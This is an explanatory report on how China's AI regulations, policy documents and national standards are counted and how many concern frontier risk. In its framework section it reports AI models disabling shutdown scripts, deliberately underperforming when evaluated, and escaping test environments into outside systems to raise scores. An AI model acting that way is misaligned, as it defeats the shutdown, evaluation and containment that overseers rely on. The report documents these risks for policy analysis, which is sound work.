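# Counts of China's national AI regulations, standards and policy documents

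## What is counted: China's AI rules and policy documents since 2017

China's central government steers artificial intelligence through development plans, ministry rules that bind companies, ethics codes and technical standards, and has no single AI law. Counting these documents is one way to gauge how much the state does to govern AI and whether it does more each year, but the counts vary widely. In October 2024 a researcher in Beijing named three binding AI regulations. In September 2026 a Chinese official said there had been around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025 alone. New rules explain only a small part of the difference, which comes mostly from what each speaker counted as a regulation.

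### Concordia AI and its reports

Kwan Yee Ng, a researcher at Concordia AI, described it in the conference talk *AI Policy in China* (2024) as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Since October 2023, Concordia has published a series of reports titled State of AI Safety in China. The first, published under the name Concordia Consulting, was about 160 pages long, according to the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023). Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, shared it with other attendees at that year's UK AI Safety Summit. The next, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), is a 107-slide deck from May 2024. Another edition followed in 2025. The latest came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, according to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia also keeps a database of Chinese AI governance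 documents.

Concordia's reports are narrower than their title may suggest. They concentrate on frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI systems, and leave out autonomous weapons and most questions of protecting AI systems from attack. Safety and security are hard to separate in Chinese texts because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Where the meaning is ambiguous, Concordia translates the word as "safety/security".

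Concordia's counts are part of an argument for international cooperation on AI safety. In its first report, Concordia wrote that foreigners understand little of what China thinks and does about AI safety, and set out to close that gap. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Ng and Tse, starts from the premise that Chinese work on AI safety is further along than most people abroad appreciate, so international coordination is quite possible. Concordia's own proposals include joint measures against frontier risks, exchanges on domestic governance, and more international money for safety research. A high count of Chinese documents helps that case, as did Concordia's best-known figure, from August 2025, that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. Concordia also now sits on the AI safety working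 group of TC260, the committee that drafts most Chinese AI safety standards. All this is a reason to look closely at what the counts include, though it doesn't make them wrong, and anyone can recount the documents because they are public.

### Five layers of documents

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, sorts the documents into five layers: guidance from the top leadership, national regulations and policies, ethics rules for science and technology, voluntary standards, and measures local governments take on their own. Ng arranged the layers roughly from harder to softer measures, but a document's layer is only a loose guide to its legal force.

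Overarching guidance comes from the Communist Party's top leadership, the State Council (the cabinet) and the national legislature's planning documents. For example, the resolution of the Party's Third Plenum in July 2024 called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Ng ranked such resolutions among the most authoritative signals of what the leadership thinks. However, they only set priorities for the rest of the state and place no obligations on companies.

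National regulations and policies come mostly from ministries and agencies, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in the lead. They include departmental rules, which are binding but rank below laws passed by the legislature and regulations of the State Council. But in the May 2024 report, Concordia also put non-binding material in this layer, including several funding calls from the National Natural Science Foundation, posts on the state security ministry's WeChat account, and a think tank's paper on governing large models. Counting every item in this layer as a regulation would therefore be a serious mistake.

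Ethics documents written specifically for AI used to be non-binding, including the principles of 2019 and the code of 2021. In 2026 ten government bodies made ethics review of AI projects a requirement, so the ethics layer now contains both binding and non-binding documents.

The Standardization Administration of China publishes most national AI standards as recommendations (GB/T), which companies may legally ignore, and a few as mandatory standards (GB). Even a voluntary document can be hard to ignore in practice. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on the security of generative AI, and the regulator bases the questions in its pre-launch chatbot test on the risks in that document, so developers who want to release a chatbot in China have little choice but to follow it.

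A national count excludes local policies. By late 2024, Ng's team had found six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, and such policies sometimes foreshadow national ones. Local documents can also have misleading names, such as the Shanghai and Shenzhen "regulations" on promoting their AI industries. Both have been in force since late 2022, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as essentially strategy papers.

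The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026), an overview from a legal directory, divides China's AI rules into three layers: general laws (on data and cybersecurity), administrative measures and technical standards. It has no layer for plans and resolutions, so a count based on it would omit the 2017 national AI plan but include the Personal Information Protection Law.

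### The binding rules

Here, an AI-specific regulation means a binding national rule written for AI or for one kind of AI service. Six rules meet this definition.

| Rule | Issuer | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | CAC in the lead | 1 March 2022 | File algorithms that can sway public opinion; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis provisions | CAC in the lead | 10 January 2023 | Verify users' identities and mark synthetic media |
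| Interim measures on generative AI services | CAC in the lead | 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data, police output and register public services |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | CAC and three other agencies | 1 September 2025 | Put visible labels on content and hidden ones in its metadata |
| AI ethics review measures (trial) | MIIT, the industry ministry, and nine other bodies | 2 April 2026 | Have an ethics committee review projects before they start |
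| Interim measures on human-like interactive services ("AI companions") | CAC and four other agencies | 15 July 2026 | Disclose that the user is talking to AI, guard against dependency, and offer minors no virtual partners |

(The Legal 500 dates the ethics measures to March 2026. Concordia and the lawyers of the Chinese firm Han Kun both give 2 April.)

The first three are the ones Ng named in 2024. All three require a provider whose service could shape public opinion to file its algorithm with the state and carry out a security assessment. The CAC built this mechanism for recommendation algorithms and then extended it. For generative AI, it has grown into something close to a licence. According to Concordia, a developer must test its model against a question bank, give regulators access to the model before launch, and get approval from both the provincial and the national cyberspace authority.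 By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered, 238 of them that year.

China added no binding rules for the next two years, so the count stayed at three. Concordia reported in May 2024 that no new binding rule on frontier AI had appeared in the previous six months, and its review of that year found that the notable changes were in guidance and standards. A count of all documents would have risen over the same two years.

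The labelling measures ended the pause, though how new they were is debatable. They apply to providers that the three earlier rules already covered, and Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) describes them as implementing duties already in those rules. The measures added details on how to label and required platforms that distribute content to check files for the hidden marks.

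The two rules of 2026 go further. The ethics measures cover universities and research institutes as well as companies, and certain high-risk projects need a further round of review by outside experts. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the final text with the draft, which required institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit". The ministries deleted that phrase, which is a large part of why the measures belong among the binding rules.

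The CAC mostly loosened its rule on AI companions during drafting. It narrowed the scope from all human-like AI to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and it replaced a duty to put a human in charge of a conversation about suicide with a looser duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But it made the protection of children stricter, requiring parental consent for users under 14. Soon after the rule took effect, Li (2026) reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that some major platforms had already suspended their role-play features pending review.

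There seem to have been no additions to the six since July 2026. The newest entry on Morrison Foerster's list is a non-binding governance framework from TC260, dated September 2026. The legislature's standing committee met in early November and, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation, Antarctica and water. The only AI item was ratifying an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which commits China as a state but places no duties on companies.

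Only four of the six rules count on a strict formal test, which admits departmental rules but not normative documents. Five agencies issued the companion rule in the form of a departmental rule, as a numbered order, No. 21, which the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) reproduces at its head. The three older rules also qualify. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the agencies cite them among the "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules" on which the labelling measures rest. The labelling measures themselves were attached to that notice, which was addressed to local offices. The ethics measures appear to have been issued the same way, since 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, use the verb that normally describes circulating a notice. Chinese lawyers call documents of this sort normative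 documents, and 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, describe the whole body of AI rules as "departmental rules and normative documents". Six is still the more useful figure, because a company has to comply with all of them.

### The policy documents

The earliest documents were plans and principles. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the period from the plan's release until early 2020 as a "go-go era" of ambitious targets, heavy investment and very little regulation. Governance principles followed in June 2019, guidance on ethical risks in January 2021 and a code of ethics in September 2021.

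A second group of documents begins in September 2024 with TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee revised in September 2025 and again in September 2026. In July 2025 the government issued an action plan for global AI governance. A month later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions to promote the use of AI in industry, consumption, public services and government. TC260 added guidelines on ethics and safety in May 2026.

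The list contains ten documents if each version of the framework counts separately and eight if the framework counts once. Four of the ten date from the five years to 2021 and six from the two years since September 2024. This looks like acceleration, but the list is mostly a law firm's selection for its clients rather than a complete count.

This group has no clear boundary because some general documents also cover AI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national goals for 2026 to 2030, and the Third Plenum resolution each include AI as one of many subjects. A list of documents about AI would leave both out, but ministries take direction from them at least as much as from a code of ethics. Including them raises the count from ten to twelve.

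Plans and rules can concern the same technology. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, point out that the State Council's 2017 plan called for developers to build assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that its AI Plus opinions called for faster development of companion-type applications. Eight months after those opinions, five agencies issued a rule restraining such applications. A raw total counts all three as documents on AI, regardless of whether they encourage or restrain the technology.

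### Borderline cases

How far the binding total can stretch depends on a handful of decisions.

The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets out how to apply the labels and took effect on the same day as the labelling measures. It could be counted as a regulation, because it is binding and the standards authority wrote it for AI. Most people would class it as a standard, and a tally that includes it in both categories counts it twice.

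The Cybersecurity Law is harder to classify. On 28 October 2025 the legislature added an Article 20 on AI, under which the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight. The Legal 500 notes that this raises AI governance to the level of statute. But *AI Safety in China #23*, from Concordia AI, places the article in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes in general terms what the state does, so a company cannot violate it. The law therefore belongs in a count of laws that mention AI, but not in a count of AI-specific regulations.

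The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law are not specific to AI, as The Legal 500 notes, but they apply to AI systems that handle personal information or important data. Older internet rules also apply. Morrison Foerster reads the 2018 provisions on services that can mobilise public opinion as governing the security assessments in the later AI rules, and the agencies behind the companion rule cite the State Council's regulation on protecting minors online as part of its legal basis. A count that includes these laws and rules has no natural stopping point, because copyright law and the Civil Code also apply to AI, and Chinese courts have already used both.

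At least four drafts were pending in the second half of 2026, and three of them are not yet binding. The CAC had a draft on digital virtual humans out for comment. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, and Li described a draft law on internet violence that would prohibit deepfakes used for abuse. The fourth is the draft export controls of October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that they cover 23 AI technologies and exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Concordia's newsletter headline described them as "not the end of open weight". Unlike the other three drafts, this one already comes with a duty. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and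 the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

| Items added | Running total |
|---|---|
| Four formal departmental rules | 4 |
| Labelling measures and ethics measures | 6 |
| Mandatory labelling standard | 7 |
| Cybersecurity Law, with its Article 20 | 8 |
| Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law | 10 |
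| 2018 provisions on security assessment | 11 |
| Regulation on protecting minors online | 12 |
| The four pending drafts | 16 |

Ng counted three binding regulations in 2024. The count is now six under a strict definition and twelve under a broad one, which adds the mandatory standard, the three data and cybersecurity laws and the two internet rules in the table. Even the broad count leaves out copyright law, the Civil Code and other general laws that also apply to AI. If the digital-human and export drafts become final in their present form, the strict count will rise to eight.

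### The missing AI law

None of these totals includes a comprehensive AI law, because no official draft of one exists. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) recounts that the State Council announced in mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that it would work toward such a law. The State Council's 2024 work plan still listed the law as "under preparation". A year later the wording had softened to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) interpreted as keeping the law on the agenda without giving it priority. AI legislation appears again in the 2026 plan.

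Three groups of scholars have drafted AI laws. None of the drafts has legal standing, but a careless tally could count them as laws. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in August 2023 and revised it in April 2024, and a group at the China University of Political Science and Law published its own draft in March 2024. Both are about 30 pages long. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would state principles and leave the detail to ministries.

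It is uncertain whether China will pass a comprehensive AI law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against one, partly because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University instead favored targeted rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. If that law replaced the six existing rules, the count of binding documents would fall even though the amount of regulation had risen.

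### The official figure of around 20

The figure of 20 comes from Wang Changqing, who heads the policy and international cooperation division of the China Internet Network Information Center. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that the authorities had formulated around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. Of the six binding rules, only the ethics measures and the companion rule date from that period; the labelling measures came out in March 2025. About nine-tenths of Wang's total must therefore be something else. The article's examples suggest that these are guidelines from the education, commerce, health and industry authorities on using AI in their sectors, most of which would count as policy documents here.

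Even with a fixed definition, the count depends on what a tracker treats as one entry. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, logs rules by the kind of obligation they contain, so the companion rule appears there at least three times, as a cybersecurity regulation, a design requirement and a user identification requirement, all with the same effective date. AGORA, another tracker, files by document and covers all of the labelling measures in a single entry, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

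## How many national AI standards there are

By the middle of 2026, China had issued between 40 and 65 national AI standards. This range follows from two official counts, though no official gives it. The totals that officials and experts quote run from 30 to 344, mostly because some include industry standards, which ministries issue for their own sectors, and projects that drafting committees have started but not finished. Concordia's comparison of half a year with the previous three years is better known than any of these totals, but it is a ratio and doesn't give a number of standards without more information.

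### The half-year claim

In an August 2025 op-ed for Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse wrote that in the first half of that year China had "issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years combined". The comparison covers national AI standards of every kind, not only safety standards. A reader could easily miss this because the sentence appears in a paragraph on AI safety as a political priority in China, right after the safety assessments that regulators require before launch and the removal of over 3,500 non-compliant AI products.

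Checking the ratio would require knowing how Concordia decided that a standard is about AI, whether by its title, its contents or the committee that drafted it. It would also require knowing whether Concordia counted guidance documents (GB/Z) alongside recommended and mandatory standards, whether it counted a standard in three parts once or three times, and which date it used to assign a standard to a half-year.

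Concordia AI has been more explicit about other counts. For its spring 2024 report, it collected frontier safety papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and it put the full dataset and method in a database. Its *Special Edition* newsletter on the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before, and concluded that the topic's presence had stayed about the same. Without such figures, "more than the previous three years combined" could also describe a small absolute increase.

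According to Concordia AI, the 2025 edition of State of AI Safety in China came out at the same conference and covers May 2024 to June 2025. That coverage ends at the same time as Tse's half-year, but it starts after most of the three-year comparison period had passed.

### What the ratio implies

Tse claims that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. If the second half of 2025 matched the first, the total for the year would be more than six times the yearly average for those three years.

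The comparison doesn't show how many standards there were. It would hold for four standards after three years of one each, or for 61 after three years of 20 each.

In September 2025 SAMR counted 30 national AI standards issued and 84 in development. If Tse was counting the same documents, those 30 include the standards from both the half-year and the three years before it, so the three earlier years produced at most 14, or fewer than five a year.

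The counts are so small that a few documents can change whether the claim is true. The national standard on large models, GB/T 45288, has three parts, and the sources disagree about when they came out. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), by a European standards expert posted to China, dates their publication to 29 December 2025. But CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), a slide deck from 8 July by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, already lists the three parts with their final numbers, while most of the unfinished projects listed with them have only plan numbers. This suggests the earlier date is right. But if the three years produced 12 standards and the half-year 13, moving the three parts to December would cut the half-year's count to 10 and make the claim false.

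SAC also tends to publish standards in batches. Concordia AI reported that it released three generative AI security standards on 25 April 2025. On 2 July, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standards for emerging industries* (2025), SAMR announced seven more across AI, information technology and the internet of things. A first-half tally by announcement date would miss these seven by two days, while a tally by approval date might include some of them. If three years produced only a dozen standards, a batch of seven is more than half the total and will make the half-year it is counted in look exceptional.

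### Whether the pace lasted

On 26 June 2026, Securities Times' *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* reported, citing the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), that China had developed and issued over 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025, or about 27 a year.

The split of the 40 between the early and late months depends on how many of SAMR's 30 date from before 2025. The table uses 41 for "over 40" and is based on the assumption that SAMR and SAC, which SAMR oversees, count standards the same way.

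| Of SAMR's 30, issued before 2025 | Issued January to September 2025 | Issued September 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 |
| 14 | 16 | 25 |

Both periods last about nine months. If around ten of the 30 standards were older, the pace held steady. It slowed if fewer were older and picked up if more were. In every case, at least 11 standards came out after September 2025, so the first half of that year wasn't an isolated burst.

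The official figures also provide a check on the growth that doesn't rely on Tse. At least seven national AI standards date from the first nine months of 2025: the three parts on large models, the three on generative AI security and the mandatory labelling standard. If SAMR counted all seven, at most 23 of its 30 standards are older. Even if all 23 came out between 2022 and 2024, that is fewer than eight a year, and the pace since then has been about three and a half times as high. The true multiple is probably larger, since some of the 23 may predate 2022 or there may be fewer than 23. A steep rise is therefore well supported, while a sixfold rise is plausible but depends on Concordia's count.

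The same reasoning gives the range at the start of this section. Adding between 0 and 23 older standards to the 41 issued since January 2025 gives a total of 41 to 64 by the end of June 2026.

### The official totals

The largest totals come from CESI, which houses the secretariat of the national subcommittee on AI standards. SESEC reports that by July 2025 the subcommittee and a national coordinating group had identified 280 standards for the country's AI framework, 83 of them national and 197 industry standards. By December the total was 344, with 136 national and 208 industry standards. Both totals include unfinished standards, and SESEC describes the 344 as planned.

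That explains how CESI could count 83 national standards in July when SAMR counted only 30 issued ones in September. SAMR's issued and unfinished standards total 114, which is between CESI's July and December figures for national standards, as expected if both bodies were using much the same list. National entries on CESI's list rose by 64% in half a year, and industry entries by about 6%. But this growth is in projects, which don't become issued standards until SAC approves the final text.

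CESI's slides list 25 standards on large models, but only the three parts of GB/T 45288 have final numbers. Fourteen of the 25 are for particular uses, such as steelmaking, electric power, ports, construction and office work. A count of standards on large models in July 2025 could therefore be 3, 11 or 25, depending on whether it includes drafts and sector applications.

The count also depends on which drafting committees it includes. CESI's slides list twelve national committees involved in AI standards, including those for coal, steel, medical devices and finance. TC260 drafts the standards on generative AI security, so a count of only the AI subcommittee's standards would miss them.

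MIIT's figure is the hardest to interpret. On 26 August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said at a press conference that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). He did not specify whether these were national or industry standards, or what makes a standard "key". Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026), describes the standards as successfully developed (*yanzhi*, 研制), whereas SAC's statement in June used "developed and issued". National standards alone can't account for the figure, since at most about 64 had been issued by June. MIIT issues industry standards itself, so the 200 very likely includes them, and it may also include finished drafts.

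A fourth number is a target from the AI standardization guidelines that MIIT and three other ministries issued in 2024. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research center, dates them to 5 June 2024. According to CESI, the guidelines call for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and for more than 1,000 companies to take part in promoting and applying standards. The standards target counts only additions, so comparing it with a running total such as CESI's 344 makes it look far easier to meet than it was. China has almost certainly met it, since the 40-odd national standards since January 2025 make up most of the 50 and industry standards also count.

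| Source and date | Figure | Industry standards | Unfinished projects | Sector applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 guidelines, target for 2026 | Over 50 new | Included | Excluded, as SESEC describes it | Included |
| CESI, July 2025 | 280 | Included (197) | Included | Included |
| SAMR, September 2025 | 30 issued, 84 in development | Excluded | Counted separately | Not specified |
| CESI, December 2025 | 344 | Included (208) | Included | Included |
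| SAC, June 2026 | Over 40 since January 2025 | Excluded | Excluded | Some, such as consumer devices |
| MIIT, August 2026 | Nearly 200 | Very likely included | Possibly included | Not specified |

In November 2026, Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, reported from a SAMR press conference that 78 national AI standards were being translated into 12 languages and that the first 15 foreign-language versions were out. If all 78 are finished standards, SAC must have issued at least 14 in the five months after June, which is possible at the recent pace. The 78 could also include drafts. Fu also reports that China is leading 29 foundational and 49 applied international standards. These also total 78, by coincidence, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

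### One standard or nine

People who agree on all of this can still get different totals from the same documents, because many Chinese standards come in parts. The 2026 series on grading the intelligence of AI devices has one standard number, GB/Z 177. SESEC lists nine parts that were in the final stage of approval in December 2025, each with its own project number: a reference framework, general requirements, and separate parts for mobile devices, small computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. The series would count as one entry by standard number, or up to nine by part.

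Officials seem to count each part of a series as a separate standard. On the day SAC gave its figure of over 40, SAMR released a series on how AI agents connect to one another, which Securities Times described as seven national standards. Counted this way, the series on large models, agents and devices make up 19 standards, if all nine device parts are out. Counting each series once would cut the total since January 2025 from 41 to about 25.

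Counting each part of a series as a separate standard affects growth as well as totals. If committees used to write single standards and now write series, the count will rise faster than the number of subjects covered. For example, earphones and speakers could be covered in two sections of one document or in two documents, and the choice has little to do with how much the state is governing AI.

The agent and device series began as guidance documents, and experts at the December meeting told SESEC that such documents may later become voluntary or even mandatory national standards. A tally that included both the guidance document and the resulting standard would count the same content twice.

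### From voluntary to mandatory

Some retellings of Tse's claim drop the word "standards". According to one online version in circulation by May 2026, China had fitted three years of regulatory output into six months, and the standards expected in 2026 would be a wall of compliance for foreign companies. This changes the meaning, because nearly all the standards in the half-year total were voluntary, with exceptions such as the mandatory labelling standard.

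The retelling may become more accurate. A July 2026 plan for mandatory national standards lists 29 items, the first of which is on the security of AI agents. Only the items on AI belong in a count of AI standards, and they belong with the unfinished projects until SAC issues them. A few mandatory standards would barely change the totals above, but companies would have to comply with them, whereas the nine parts on grading devices are voluntary.

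## How many of the documents deal with safety and frontier risk

Few of China's AI documents deal with frontier risk, and none of the main ones requires companies to test for it. Of the 19 prominent documents graded below, between five and seven name a frontier risk, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control. Between one and three of those also call for tests. Safety documents are overrepresented in this selection, so the share among all Chinese AI documents is almost certainly lower. Many of the national standards in the official totals cover topics such as steelmaking or earphones.

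Concordia AI doesn't seem to publish a count of the Chinese AI documents that deal with safety and frontier risk. Its newsletter covers frontier-risk passages one document at a time. Its database of safety research holds over 700 technical papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025.

### What a keyword count would measure

Searching for *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", would be nearly useless for identifying the documents that deal with safety. The Chinese name of TC260, the cybersecurity committee, contains the word. The title of its standard on generative AI services contains it twice, once for cybersecurity and once for the security of the service.

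The word *anquan* also covers very different problems within a single text. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists hallucinations, biased algorithms and stolen model weights as *anquan* risks, along with "supply chain security", which includes foreign export controls that cut off China's chips. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations. None of these problems is a frontier risk in itself.

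Searching English translations can also mislead. The official English text of the framework's first version, reproduced by SESEC (2025), refers to "safety and security risks". In the second version, *anquan* is translated as "safety" throughout, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). A search for "security" could therefore find fewer matches in the second version even where the Chinese hadn't changed.

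### Three grades

Grading documents by how they address frontier risk gives a more useful count. A grade 1 document names such a risk, a grade 2 document also calls for testing for it, and a grade 3 document makes that testing compulsory.

| Document | What it contains on frontier risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The six binding rules, 2022–2026 | Main duties concern content, data, labels, ethics review and emotional dependency | None |
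| National Emergency Response Plan | Lists AI safety in general | None |
| Three generative AI security standards, April 2025 | No frontier risk in published accounts | None, provisionally |
| TC260 guide to AI emergency response, September 2025 | Grades incidents without explicitly addressing frontier risks | None |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Names data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches | None |
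| TC260 technical document on generative AI, February 2024 | Deception, self-replication, weapons misuse | 1 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Loss of control, weapons knowledge | 1 |
| Joint guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | 1, borderline |
| TC260 report on agent safety, 2026 | Limits on autonomy, means of intervention | 1, borderline |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Loss of control, weapons knowledge, a general call for safety assessment | 1 or 2 |
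| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Loss of control, deception of evaluators, autonomous cyberattack, a general assessment scheme | 1 or 2 |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | Tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse | 2 |

Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 reach grade 2 only if a general call for safety assessment counts as a request to test the frontier risks named in the same document. The benchmark is a clearer case because it has a category for frontier safety. However, Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the benchmark's risks. The benchmark comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. Taking part is voluntary. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their models, and CAICT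 then issues certificates and publishes results.

No document in the table reaches grade 3. The closest thing to a grade 3 document is an outline that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published for the next version of their model AI law. The outline would have developers assess and prevent catastrophic crises caused by technical loss of control, but it has no legal standing. The planned mandatory standard on agents could become the first grade 3 document if its final text includes tests for loss of control.

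### The generative AI security standards

China came closest to a compulsory frontier-risk test in February 2024, when TC260 published its technical document on generative AI, the basis of the regulator's pre-launch chatbot test. According to Ng, TC260 told providers in the document to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The document also covered misuse for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. But it had no concrete testing requirements for any of these risks, although it set detailed procedures for checking training data and model output.

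Three months later, TC260 released the first draft of a national standard based on the document. The draft didn't specify the long-term risks. CSET (2025) says the draft addresses some cybersecurity concerns but mainly aims to stop models from producing content the Communist Party objects to. CSET includes pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power in this category.

TC260 was still interested in frontier risks and discussed them at length in a framework it published that September. But the warning had moved from a document that chatbot developers could hardly ignore to one with much less practical force, probably because a standard needs requirements a company can check and nobody had written any for self-replication.

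China finalised the standard in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The final text lists 31 main risks, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. CSET had counted more than 30 in the February 2024 document, so the list stayed about the same length. China Media Project doesn't mention the long-term warning returning in the final text, but its account may have left that out, so the grade in the table is provisional.

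Two companion standards, on data labelling and on training data, are even harder to grade because their full text may not be public. China finalised both in April 2025, but CSET had found no public full text of either by 19 December. Given their subjects, they probably don't include a test for frontier risk. CSET calls the delays a step backward in transparency. The delays also limit any count based on content, because a standard can enter the official total months before outsiders can read it.

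### Three versions of the framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers frontier risk most often and in the most detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises version 1.0's passage on loss of control: it could not be ruled out that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, made preventing loss of control a governing principle, and proposed countermeasures, including "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

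Version 3.0 describes behaviour that has already occurred. It cites industry reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task and that others deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation. It also describes models breaking out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores, which fits the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. TC260 classifies all these behaviours as inherent risks of models, alongside hallucination. It still lists escape from human control among the wider effects on society, and the preface adds a warning that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace.

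This is a substantial change in two years. Version 1.0 could be read as speculation about AI in the distant future, while version 3.0 tells developers that their test results may be unreliable because the model is hiding its capabilities.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the framework's version 1.0 already warned of malicious actors gaining knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 explained in more detail how this danger arises. Models train on broad data that may include the basics of weapons science, and some can also look up more. In the English text quoted by China Daily, extremists could use such systems to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons. The framework proposed keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data.

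Version 3.0 has a section on cyberattacks, which says AI has made them possible for people with little skill. It warns that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could start an attack without anyone asking for one. Coverage of biological and chemical weapons became more detailed from 1.0 to 2.0, but a further increase in 3.0 has not been established. Four days before the release of 3.0, a headline in AI Safety in China reported that the AI regulator had flagged both loss-of-control and AI-related biological risks.

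*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework also calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. Version 3.0 keeps that aim, but neither it nor the earlier version includes the guidelines.

None of the three versions is binding. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to even though it isn't compulsory. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre acknowledged that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*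 (2026) also lists the centre as a drafter.

### Emergency plans, the Five-Year Plan and agents

More authoritative documents contain less about frontier risk. In the op-ed that made the half-year claim, Tse wrote that the National Emergency Response Plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. This grouping suggests that the state takes AI emergencies seriously. But the listing alone doesn't count as naming a frontier risk, because "AI safety" could mean anything from a data leak to a model escaping human control.

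TC260's September 2025 emergency response guide is more detailed, with a scheme for classifying and grading AI incidents, but Concordia AI noted that the guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks.

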